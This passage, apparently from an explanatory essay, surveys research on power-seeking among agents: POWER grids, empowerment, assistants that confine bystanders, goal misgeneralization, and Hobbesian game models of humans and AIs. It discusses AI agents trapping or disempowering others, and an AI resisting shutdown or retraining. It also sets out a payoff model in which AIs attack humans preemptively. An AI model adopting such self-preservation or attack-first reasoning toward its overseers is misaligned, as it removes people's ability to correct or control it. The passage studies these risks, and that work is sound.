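The result is a POWER value for each agent at each joint position. The AI agent's value measures how well that agent could do given the human agent's policy, much as in Stavrianos and Turner's definition. The human agent's value measures how well that agent actually does with a policy it learned before the AI agent had any aims. The human agent might do better if it could adjust its policy.

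Harris and Suo then calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all joint positions. A correlation of 1 means that positions good for one agent are equally good for the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to be bad for the other.

The first grid is three cells by three. Both agents can occupy the same cell, so there are 81 joint positions. When the agents have identical reward functions, their POWER is equal at every joint position and the correlation is 1. The human agent has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI agent is in the centre (0.921) than when their positions are reversed (0.914), because the AI agent is better at pursuing their shared reward.

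When the correlation between the two agents' reward functions is zero, the correlation between their POWER is about −0.5. The human agent now has the most POWER when it stands in the centre with the AI agent stuck in a corner. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that positions that help one agent pursue its goals tend to hinder the other, even though their goals are unrelated.

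They also tested how much agreement would remove the conflict. With some probability they gave both agents the same reward function, and otherwise they gave them unrelated ones. This probability equals the correlation between the rewards, and the POWER correlation reached zero when it was about 0.2. The threshold depends on how the rewards are mixed. Correlation is also a crude measure of agreement, because an AI agent could share most of the human agent's preferences and still love the few outcomes the human agent hates most, and so steer towards them.

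### The maze

The larger experiment used a maze with 31 open cells and unrelated goals throughout. Harris and Suo compared short-sighted agents, with a discount rate of 0.1, and far-sighted ones, with a rate of 0.99. They also compared agents that could pass through each other with agents that could not occupy the same cell. The POWER correlations were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
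|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Preventing the agents from passing through each other made the conflict between short-sighted agents milder. In one comparison, the human agent stays in the same place while the AI agent is either beside it in a corridor or further away at a junction, where the AI agent has more options. When the agents can pass through each other, the human agent's POWER is 0.680 with the AI agent in the corridor and 0.653 with it at the junction. Under the new rule, an AI agent in the corridor is in the way, and the figures become 0.640 and 0.651. The AI agent also has less POWER when the two are adjacent, so both do better with some distance between them, and this shared interest offsets part of the conflict.

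The same rule made things worse for far-sighted agents. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and an AI agent standing at the mouth can trap the human agent inside. When the human agent is in the corridor and the AI agent is two steps from being able to block the exit, the human agent's POWER is unusually low and the AI agent's is at its highest. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as Harris and Suo raised the discount rate above 0.9.

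The AI agent probably benefits because its rewards depend on both agents' positions. A free human agent goes where its own policy takes it. If the AI agent can either let the human agent out or keep it in, it can influence both positions and choose among more combinations of them. Here control over another agent is useful for a wide range of goals, which neither the single-agent theorems nor the constant-sum theorem could establish.

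### How much of this is a tendency to dominate?

The negative correlations on the open grid arise because the agents' rewards depend on their joint positions, even though the agents can pass through each other and so never block each other. Each time the AI agent moves, the human agent faces a new set of rewards for the cells around it. Similarly, two flatmates who share a thermostat will quarrel over it even if their preferred temperatures are statistically unrelated.

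Suppose instead that each agent cared only about its own cell. On the open grid, each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all 81 combinations of positions would be exactly zero. The misalignment on the open grid therefore comes entirely from giving each agent preferences about where the other one is. Some real agents, such as guards, have goals that include such preferences. A delivery robot has little reason to care which street its rival is on, unless the rival is at the charger.

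The conflict is also mostly one-sided. Whenever the agents can pass through each other, the AI agent's POWER hardly depends on where the human agent stands. Harris and Suo attribute this to the AI agent's ability to predict a fixed policy and exploit it from almost anywhere. The human agent, however, loses POWER when the AI agent has room to manoeuvre. On average over goals, then, the human agent has a reason to confine the more capable AI agent, which has almost no reason to confine it in return. This is nearly the opposite of the more capable agent having a drive to dominate. The AI agent has a substantial reason to restrict the human agent only in the corridor.

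Even there, the human agent's policy is frozen. It learned to move around the maze when the AI agent was wandering at random, and it keeps entering the dead end no matter how often it gets trapped. A human agent that could learn would probably stay out of the corridor, or leave as soon as the AI agent approached. The pair's policies are not a Nash equilibrium, because only the AI agent is responding to the other's behavior. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) distinguishes between what a person believes they can achieve and what they can effectively achieve, since the person may be wrong about how others will behave. The human agent in the maze is set up to be wrong in this way, because it still acts as if the AI agent were moving at random.

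Freezing the policy is more defensible if AI systems learn too fast for people to respond in time. It is a bad model of the two delivery robots, which are about equally capable.

A high POWER value means that being able to close the corridor is valuable on average over random goals. It also doesn't measure how often the AI agent would close it. Closing it would count as domination, because the AI agent would have lasting control that the human agent could not undo. But the AI agent would have to keep standing at the mouth of the corridor, and many goals would be better served elsewhere. A robot that has changed the charger's code doesn't have this problem, because it can leave the charger and make deliveries.

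A correlation of −0.54 measures how consistently the agents' interests diverge across positions, but not how much either agent stands to lose. In the pair of positions above, the AI agent's move to a junction lowers the human agent's POWER by 0.027, or about 4 percent.

Harris and Suo acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their results as existence proofs based on a few examples, and note that real rewards are usually sparser than their uniform random ones. They also found that the outcome depends fairly strongly on how the AI agent moves while the human agent is learning. A more general worry is about treating reward functions as goals. Turner's own copy of the 2021 post now opens with a warning that this is a misconception about trained systems, because rewards shape an AI system during training without necessarily becoming its goal. This worry doesn't apply to the agents in the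 maze, whose policies are calculated to be optimal for their rewards, but it does apply to any conclusions about trained systems.

### What later work has added

Harris released the code for these experiments as a toolkit called POWERplay so that others could design their own grids and test whether the misalignment is as common as it seems. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might treat human override as something to minimize, credits POWERplay with making power-seeking measurable in settings with several agents. That is slightly too strong, because POWERplay estimates how valuable a position is to an agent, not whether agents go there.

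*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer set of grids to show that one person can lose power even when neither cares where the other stands. It puts three agents on a five-by-five board with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each head for their own goal cell, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. An AI assistant learns to help the user, and its training gives no weight to the bystander. Yang and colleagues measure how strongly the bystander's actions affect the state of the board three steps later. They count the bystander as disempowered if this influence is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random on the same board.

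Across 400 random layouts, this happened in between 27 and 96 percent of cases, depending on the assistant's abilities and goal. The rate was highest for an assistant that worked out the user's goal and tried to achieve it, and that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The rate was lowest for an assistant with the same abilities that aimed to increase the user's influence over the board. It had learned to expect a bystander that moved about, so it gained little by freezing one.

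Two objectives that both sound helpful therefore led to very different behaviour when the assistant had the same opportunity to control someone. Greater ability did not consistently raise the rate. For the assistant that aimed to increase the user's influence, the rate was 43 percent when it could only push adjacent boxes and 56 percent when it could also pull them. It fell to 31 percent when the assistant could move any box on the board, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user without harming the bystander.

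Some of the losses involved no interference. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need that corner. The bystander loses power, or at least fails to gain any, but "domination" is too strong a word for this. The percentages also count every loss, however slight.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the bystander's influence as well as the user's. This change increased the bystander's influence in 52 percent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Their bystander, like the human agent in the maze, never adapts, and they describe studying one that does as an important next step.

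Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied agents that learn together. They define one agent's power over another as the amount by which it could reduce the other's reward if it turned hostile for a single step. By this measure, an agent whose actions are all equally bad for you has no power over you, since its choice makes no difference.

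Li and Dennis illustrate the measure with a small game. If both players choose X, each gets 3, but a hostile partner could reduce a player who chooses X to 0. Choosing Y guarantees 2. A player that cares only about reward chooses X. If it also subtracts the other's power over it, multiplied by a weight λ, then X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so Y is better once λ exceeds one third. Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium always exists when all agents make this kind of trade-off. Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly, because each agent's payoff now depends on what the others could have done as well as on what they do. Li and Dennis therefore construct a second game, in which an adversary occasionally takes over one of the players, and show that its equilibria match those of the game with the power penalty.

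They then tested the idea in a simulated kitchen where two cooks can use a shared pot nearby or private pots further away. The shared pot is faster, but either cook can ruin the other's soup in it by adding a wrong ingredient. Cooks trained only for reward used the shared pot. Cooks trained to limit each other's power gave up about 10 percent of their reward, and each had roughly 60 percent less power over the other. Each cook could become safer by using its own pot instead of taking control of the shared one. A delivery robot whose rival controls the charger has the same option if it can get a second charger.

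## Agents rewarded for control itself: empowerment

The delivery robots, the AI agent in the maze and Li and Dennis's cooks all had other tasks, and control mattered to them only because it affected their rewards or their safety. Some researchers have built agents that have no task and act only to gain influence over what happens next. Control is a base drive for these agents on the second reading, a motive in its own right, so they show how agents with such a motive behave when other agents are present.

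In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure for these agents to maximise and called it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the intuition in *Empowerment* by asking whether you would rather own a corkscrew than not. Most people would choose to own one even with no bottle to open, because it is better to be prepared.

### Measuring control in bits

An agent's empowerment is the channel capacity between its next *n* actions and what it senses afterwards. In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can reliably get through a noisy line. Here the agent sends a message with its actions, the world is the line, and the same agent receives the message later through its sensors. Empowerment in a state *r* is

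E(*r*) = max I(*S*; *A* | *r*)

*A* is the sequence of actions and *S* is what the agent senses at the end. *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S*. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions.

When each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. For example, a robot that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions on a grid has 25 possible two-step action sequences, but many end in the same cell. In the open, it can reach 13 cells, which gives 3.7 bits. In a corner, it can reach 6, which gives 2.6 bits. In a dead end with a box blocking the way out, every sequence leaves it where it is, so its empowerment is 0.

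Noise lowers empowerment. A button that lets the robot open or close a door gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If the door does the opposite of what the robot chose one time in ten, the button gives only 0.53 bits, and if the door moves at random, the button gives none.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that empowerment, unlike POWER, is defined without a goal. But both measure what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. A robot that has the code for its charger gets the same empowerment from the code whether or not it ever uses it.

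Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, the box makes no difference to its empowerment. If it can both push and see the box, its empowerment is highest near the box, where it can bring about more outcomes that it can tell apart. If the box won't move, it is an obstacle, and empowerment is lower near it. Another agent can likewise raise an agent's empowerment, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

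### What the motive does to an agent on its own

An agent that maximises empowerment tends to move to central positions. In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce from the 2005 work, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high empowerment tend to be closer on average to the rest of the maze, although the agent looks only five steps ahead. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so these agents try to stay alive without being instructed to.

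Empowerment maximisers are also poor at completing tasks. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment maximiser won't go to a place with few options, even if its designer wants it to. A delivery robot built this way would wait at a busy junction with a full battery and never enter the narrow alley where the customer lives. Like the robot that guards a station it no longer needs, it would give up deliveries to keep control it never uses.

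The motive to gain control can also disappear. If the agent in the maze looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is the same everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after all-powerful beings who see no structure in the world. A drive for control therefore need not be unlimited. But the limit depends on how many outcomes the agent can sense and how far ahead it looks, so better sensors or a bigger world may give it a reason to move again.

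### When two such agents meet

Suppose our robot can also spend a step switching the shared charger between open and locked, from any cell, and can see which state the charger is in. In two steps it can still reach 13 cells with the charger unchanged, or 5 with the charger switched. That makes 18 outcomes, which raises the robot's empowerment from 3.7 bits to 4.2. If its rival then flips the switch with probability one half, the charger's final state no longer depends on the robot's choice, and the robot's empowerment falls back to 3.7 bits. The robot would therefore gain empowerment by keeping the rival away from the switch, even if both batteries are full and neither will ever need to charge.

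However, this result depends on the rival behaving like noise. A rival that moved the charger only when the robot asked would add to the robot's options. Capdepuy and colleagues, whose work Salge and colleagues summarise, found that sometimes one agent could gain empowerment only at the other's expense, and sometimes selfish agents all ended up with a lot of it. In one of their models, agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction, so an agent alone in empty space had nothing to sense. An agent in a crowd could not move. When agents were evolved to maximise their own empowerment, they formed structures that gave them both neighbours to sense and room to move.

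Scarcity also shaped behaviour in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Control and Survival* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014), where several agents competed for one resource. The study varied what each agent assumed about its peers' behaviour, and the strategies that emerged resembled those of rational individuals with utility functions designed for the task.

The clearest test of relative strength is in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), which simulated two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, and joined their tips with an elastic tendon. Each agent sensed only its own angle and tried to maximise its influence over it. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the motors were of similar strength,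 both pendulums could stand upright together. Each agent then usually had less empowerment than a much stronger agent had when it dominated, so cooperation was second best for an agent that could dominate.

The stronger agent did not aim to hold the other down. It could not sense the other's angle, so the weaker pendulum mattered to it only as a source of interference. Shah and colleagues contrast their design with earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, who rewarded each agent directly for changing what others did. An agent motivated only to control its own future can still dominate another, provided the two are tied together closely enough and it is much stronger.

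It is less clear that the weaker agent had to accept this. Shah and colleagues compute a Nash equilibrium between hypothetical action plans, but only to measure how much empowerment each agent has while the other interferes. When the agents move, each picks the action that most raises its own empowerment, assuming the other does nothing at that moment. Neither can threaten, bargain or wait for the other to tire. The experiment therefore shows what happens when short-sighted agents want control, but not what agents that anticipate each other would settle on.

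Shah and colleagues simulated a larger group, in which no agent ended up in charge. It was a flock of 125 agents, each of which tended to turn the way its neighbours were heading. Without other motives, the flock soon flew in one direction, and each agent lost most of its influence over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams going opposite ways, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Seeking control worked against conformity here because an agent could keep its freedom without taking anyone else's.

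### Adding another agent's empowerment to the goal

An agent can also be rewarded for how much control another agent has. When Shah and colleagues had the right-hand pendulum maximise the left one's empowerment instead of its own, the left one stood upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not stand up alone.

The idea was by then a decade old. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used it in 2016 to build a companion for a player in a simple dungeon game. The companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

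0.5 × E(player) + 0.3 × T + 0.2 × E(companion)

T stands for transfer empowerment, the companion's potential influence on what the player will sense. It keeps the companion close enough to be useful. The companion followed the player through a narrow corridor, although without T it would have stayed in the middle of a room, where it had more possible moves. The companion also shot enemies that threatened the player, and it sacrificed itself to save the player when the player was one hit from death.

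Although the companion valued the player's control, the first version sometimes ran away from the player. It treated the player as equally likely to take any action, including shooting it, so it treated standing in front of the player as dangerous. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making the companion ignore any player action likely to leave it with no empowerment. They concluded that this kind of trust is strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

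Two years later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, created an enemy by changing the weights to +0.5 for its own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and +0.1 for its influence over what the player senses. On a platform surrounded by lava, the enemy stood in the player's way. Once it could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. The researchers then gave it the ability to heal the player, expecting this to be of little use in a fight. The enemy still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was about to die, it healed them just enough to keep them alive and too weak to get out.

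This is domination in the full sense, because the enemy's control lasts and the player can't undo it. The negative weight on the player's empowerment probably gave the enemy a reason to do harm, while the weight on its own empowerment probably led it to heal the player, since a dead player leaves it less to influence. When the experimenters lowered the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, it let the player die. A motive for control may thus keep a victim alive without doing the victim any good. The two game studies describe behaviour in a few small scenes and don't count how often it occurs, so they show what the motive can produce but give little evidence of how common that behaviour is.

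Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed using empowerment to guide robots that work among people. A robot would preserve its own empowerment and protect the empowerment of the person beside it, without having to understand a word like "harm". They present this as a secondary guide alongside the robot's main job, not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

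### Empowering one person at another's expense

Empowerment appeals to designers of assistants because a machine can give someone more options without having to guess what that person wants. Proposals to have AI systems maximise people's long-term power rest on the same hope. The study of users and bystanders in the previous section began as a test of this idea. Its earlier version, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), used small grids with an assistant, a user who starts trapped in a corner, and a bystander. In the main layout, the user and the bystander each have to touch a key and then reach a star. Both can stand on the star at once, and neither's reward affects the other's.

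The assistant isn't given either person's goal. It estimates the user's empowerment by assuming that the user moves at random and measuring how much the user's first move affects where they end up. Yang and colleagues also tried three simpler proxies for empowerment: how spread out the user's final positions are, how many of them are distinct, and how unpredictable they are.

With all four objectives, the assistant learned to push a box into a hallway, which freed the user and shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, but its objective gave no weight to the bystander's freedom, so it had no reason to prefer that option. Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of this layout by moving the key and the star, and the assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway itself, where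 the assistant could not push the box.

Limiting the assistant's abilities did not solve the problem. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. Another could move boxes from a distance and freeze the bystander for four steps, and it froze the bystander increasingly often during training. But the random layouts in the previous section showed that this result depends on the layout.

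The rate of 106 in 110 should also be read with caution, because all these versions have the same walls and boxes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand and that the effect requires a bottleneck. They later added a theorem that makes this condition explicit by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Suppose the trained assistant closes the bystander's exit ten more times than the reference does, and each closure lowers the bystander's long-run empowerment by at least half a bit. The bystander then loses at least 5 bits, and ends up worse off unless the assistant's other behaviour gives back 5 bits or more. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains, but designers can use it to look for places where one action helps the user and confines someone else.

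Yang and colleagues had expected that adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective would not fully solve the problem. It worked better than they expected, though the user earned less, as the previous section described. In one layout they examined closely, both people still did better with this assistant than with one that acted at random. A hospital robot would face a harder problem because it would have to know what each of the many people around it can do.

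None of these assistants aimed to increase its own control. They restricted the bystander because they were maximising someone else's control, so a designer can't rule out domination just by making sure that an AI system has no self-interested goals.

### Could the motive arise without a designer?

Designers deliberately gave these agents a motive to seek control. The second reading would apply to AI systems in general only if training for other goals also produced that motive.

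The key-hoarding agent in the first section is one example of how this might happen. The classic example is in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues. An agent in a simple game earns reward for collecting apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and others trained on 200-step episodes. In longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. After that, those trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on long ones. They had partly learned to pursue shields for their own sake, because during training that worked as well as pursuing them for protection.

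The reward was correct throughout. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point with an agent trained to collect a coin at the end of a game level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The shield experiment is also evidence that the problem can be fixed. The agents that trained on long episodes had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and they switched to apples more readily. Similarly, a robot that had practised with plenty of chargers and with too few would be less likely to confuse holding the code with making deliveries. But designers have to think of the situations in which control is useless and include them in training. The experiment is about a means becoming an end. It doesn't show that the end would be power over others, because a shield protects its owner without taking anything from anyone.

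*Active Inference* (2026) describes another way agents can gain control. It concerns agents that act to keep their model of the world accurate. As such an agent explores, it comes to believe it has more control, although nobody told it to seek control. But once an agent optimises a reward or has particular preferences, according to the paper, it considers a narrower range of actions and its empowerment falls. Learning about the world may therefore increase an agent's control without the agent wanting it, while pursuing a definite goal tends to reduce that control.

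### The need for control in people and animals

The best evidence that a learning process can produce a motive for control comes from living things. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner argued that the need for control has a biological basis. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* describes a typical experiment, in which the subject first picks between two branches. One leads to a choice between two actions, and the other leads to a single required action. Humans, rats, pigeons and monkeys all tend to prefer the branch with the choice. According to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, they do so even when choosing takes more effort and doesn't improve the outcome.

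People also seem to suffer when they lack control. *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* cites work linking the belief that one has no control to learned helplessness and depression. Empowerment may capture part of this effect, since *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites a study in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

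An animal may also prefer to have a choice because it is curious, or because it wants to try both actions in case one turns out to be better later. In that case it values choice as a means, which fits the first reading of "base drive". Across the four experiments in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, choosing generally motivated people more when it gave them more actual control, but they also preferred tasks that took less effort. This suggests that they did not value control above everything else.

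Klyubin and colleagues proposed a reason evolution might produce such a motive. Natural selection gives an organism very little feedback on any particular decision, so the organism benefits from an inner signal that works in many situations, much as pain makes an animal move away from fire without calculating its chances of survival. Salge and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that the simulations have not settled. If it is right, there is some reason to expect a similar signal in AI systems that train on many different tasks and are rewarded only at the end of a long task, since keeping options open is useful in most tasks.

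The analogy between animals and AI systems is weaker because animals have to stay alive through every task, while a training run can reset an AI system after each episode. Designers can also add tasks in which extra control is worthless. The psychological evidence, moreover, concerns influence over one's own life. A rat that prefers to choose its own lever shows no interest in choosing another rat's lever, and a person can satisfy a need for control by having a say in their own work. The evidence makes a learned motive for control plausible in an AI system, but it gives much less reason to expect a motive to dominate, which would also require that other agents get in the way or are worth controlling.

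A test based on the animal experiment could offer an AI agent two routes. On one, the agent chooses between two tools. The other is a slightly longer detour that involves no task and gives it control of both. One tool would be enough, and the agent would already have ample experience that both always work. If the agent kept taking the detour, it would be showing a preference for control that its task doesn't explain. To find out whether that preference extends to domination, the tester would have to make the extra tool one that another agent needs.

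## Attacking first out of fear: from Hobbes to a model of humans and AI

An agent with no wish to control anyone may still try to dominate another agent because it fears what the other will do. Suppose both delivery robots would be content to share the charger, but neither can be sure that the other won't change the access code tonight. Changing the code first is then a kind of self-defence. Hobbes made this argument about people in *Leviathan* (1651).

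Hobbes's argument in chapter 13 starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Even a weak person can kill a strong one by trickery or with help, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. Similar abilities give people similar hopes of getting what they want, and when two people want something they can't both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to band together and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty. The invaders then face the same danger from whoever comes next. Hobbes concludes that the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", mastering as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is powerful enough to be a threat.

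This can happen even if most people are not aggressive. Hobbes thought that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but they would not survive for long by defence alone, so they have to expand too. They only want to be safe and would stop expanding once they were, whereas the conquerors have control as a base drive on the second reading, a motive in its own right.

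Tarsney and Carlsmith expected power-seeking mainly from agents far stronger than their rivals, because such agents can expect to succeed. Hobbes's people are near-equals. Attacking a near-equal is less likely to work, but waiting to be attacked is also dangerous, and Hobbes gives no numbers for comparing the two risks.

### When protection looks like a threat

People can escape Hobbes's predicament by setting up a government that punishes attackers, but states have no such authority above them. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined how states that want only security can end up threatening one another. A security dilemma arises when the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether preparations for attack look different from preparations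 for defence. Jervis combined these conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack and defence look alike | Attack and defence look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous world: even states that want only security threaten one another | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may still pay |
| **Defence has the advantage** | Arming alarms others, but all can be fairly secure at once | The safest world |

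A robot could protect itself by storing a copy of the charger's administrator code, so that it can get back in after a lockout. But it could also use the copy to lock out its rival, and the rival can't tell which it intends. If the first robot to change the code keeps the charger all night, the robots are in the most dangerous of these worlds. A spare battery would also protect the robot, without giving its rival a reason to be afraid.

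Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) argues that states can reveal benign motives without endangering themselves only if attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, every state has reason to arm defensively, so others learn little from seeing a state do so, and a peaceful state must make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. Similarly, if every robot carried a spare battery, a rival couldn't tell from a robot's battery whether a lockout was coming.

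Jervis also used the prisoner's dilemma to work out when cooperation is likely. Cooperation is more likely when each side gains little by exploiting the other and loses little by being exploited, when both gain a lot from peace and lose a lot from mutual conflict, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Each of these conditions except the last corresponds to a number in a payoff matrix, so one can test an argument about fear by changing the numbers.

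### Humans and AIs in a state of nature

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein built such a matrix for people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as another, and assume the AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want.

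Under current law an AI system is its developer's property, so the developer may switch it off or retrain it at will. The developer often has good reason to, since it gains by replacing a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The AIs can foresee this, and a system that no longer runs can't achieve its goals. Salib and Goldstein call this a "state of nature", after Hobbes, because the law doesn't protect the AIs.

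Each player can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it includes anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein suppose that either side would try to make its victory permanent, because a weakened opponent could regroup and strike back. A successful attack therefore amounts to domination. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

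| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore them, humans get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring the AIs. The same comparison holds for the AIs, so attacking is each side's dominant strategy and mutual attack is the only equilibrium, as in the robots' prisoner's dilemma.

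Salib and Goldstein base the payoffs on four assumptions:

1. Attacking can be valuable, because the winner gets to use resources that the other side would have consumed.
2. Attacks have costs, including weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack.
3. Attack has the advantage over defence, so a side does better by attacking than by having to defend itself.
4. Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

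In the matrix, each side has two reasons to attack. One is fear, since a side that ignores an attacker gets 0 instead of 1000. The other is greed, since a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5000 instead of 3000. Hobbes's modest people have only the first reason. When greed is also present, reassurance can't help, because humans would do better by attacking even if they knew for certain that the AIs would never attack.

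Salib and Goldstein say the exact numbers don't matter, only how they compare. But their assumptions don't determine whether the value they set at 5000 should be larger than the one they set at 3000. An attacker gains resources under the first assumption and loses some under the second, and the loss could be larger than the gain.

### Changing one number

Suppose a lone attack yields 2500 instead of 5000, either because the fighting destroys more or because the winner loses the work the other side would have done. The attacker still captures resources, attacking is still better than defending, and mutual attack still destroys the most. But if the AIs ignore humans, humans now get more by ignoring them (3000) than by attacking (2500). If the AIs attack, humans still do better by attacking too. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria.

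Which choice is better depends on *q*, the probability that the other side attacks:

Attacking yields 1000*q* + 2500(1 − *q*) = 2500 − 1500*q*

Ignoring yields 0 × *q* + 3000(1 − *q*) = 3000 − 3000*q*

Attacking is better when 2500 − 1500*q* is greater than 3000 − 3000*q*, which is true when *q* is above one third.

If a lone attack yields *L*, and *L* is below 3000, the same steps give a threshold of (3000 − *L*)/(4000 − *L*). The threshold is 1/2 when *L* is 2000 and 1/11 when *L* is 2900. As *L* approaches 3000, the payoff from peace, an agent needs less fear of being attacked to attack first. If *L* is above 3000, attacking is the better choice even for an agent with no such fear.

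Fear can also spread from one side to the other. Suppose the AIs would prefer peace but think there is a 40 percent chance that humans will attack. That is above the threshold, so the AIs attack. Humans who know what the AIs believe will expect this and attack too, even if they had not intended to. Hobbes's conquerors could lead peaceful people to attack without being a majority. If more than a third of the strangers one might meet were conquerors, even modest people would do better by attacking strangers. With fewer conquerors, people might still attack because they overestimated the number, or suspected that others overestimated it.

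Greed on one side is enough to cause conflict. Deleting software takes little effort, so humans might gain 5000 by attacking alone, while the AIs would gain only 2500 by doing the same. Humans would then attack no matter what they expected the AIs to do. The AIs would have preferred peace, but they would attack because humans were going to. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down an AI system keeps the benefits, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. So a company might start a conflict that humanity would be better off avoiding.

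Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the state of nature could be a stag hunt or a game of Chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many kinds of conflict and is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest case is a sensible way to test a remedy, since one that works there should also work in easier cases, but it is weaker support for their claim that conflict is the default.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026) report in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* that Totschnig starts from a stag hunt. For a time, humans and an AGI might each be able to eliminate the other, and war could then break out even if both were well disposed. Totschnig advises humans to surrender first if the chance that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

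If a lone attack is worth 2500, this would work as long as the AIs could see that humans had given up the option of attacking. The AIs would then leave humans alone, because peace is worth 3000 to them. If a lone attack is worth 5000, they would attack. Mossakowski and Grass call Totschnig's model too static, because each side moves only once and humans cannot show that they are willing to cooperate. More moves would give both sides better information, but an AI that gains more from conquest than from peace would still have no reason to cooperate. Mossakowski and Grass therefore also want to change what AIs value, by gradually giving them more autonomy as they develop, much as parents do with children.

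### Protections that keep AIs obedient

Salib and Goldstein look for a change in the law that would end the prisoner's dilemma without changing what the AIs want. Threatening them with punishment would not work, because they already expect humans to shut them down and have nothing further to lose. Another option is to give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Humans could still make them work on human projects nearly all the time, so the humans' uncooperative move becomes exploiting the AIs. In this matrix the first number is the AIs' payoff:

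| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

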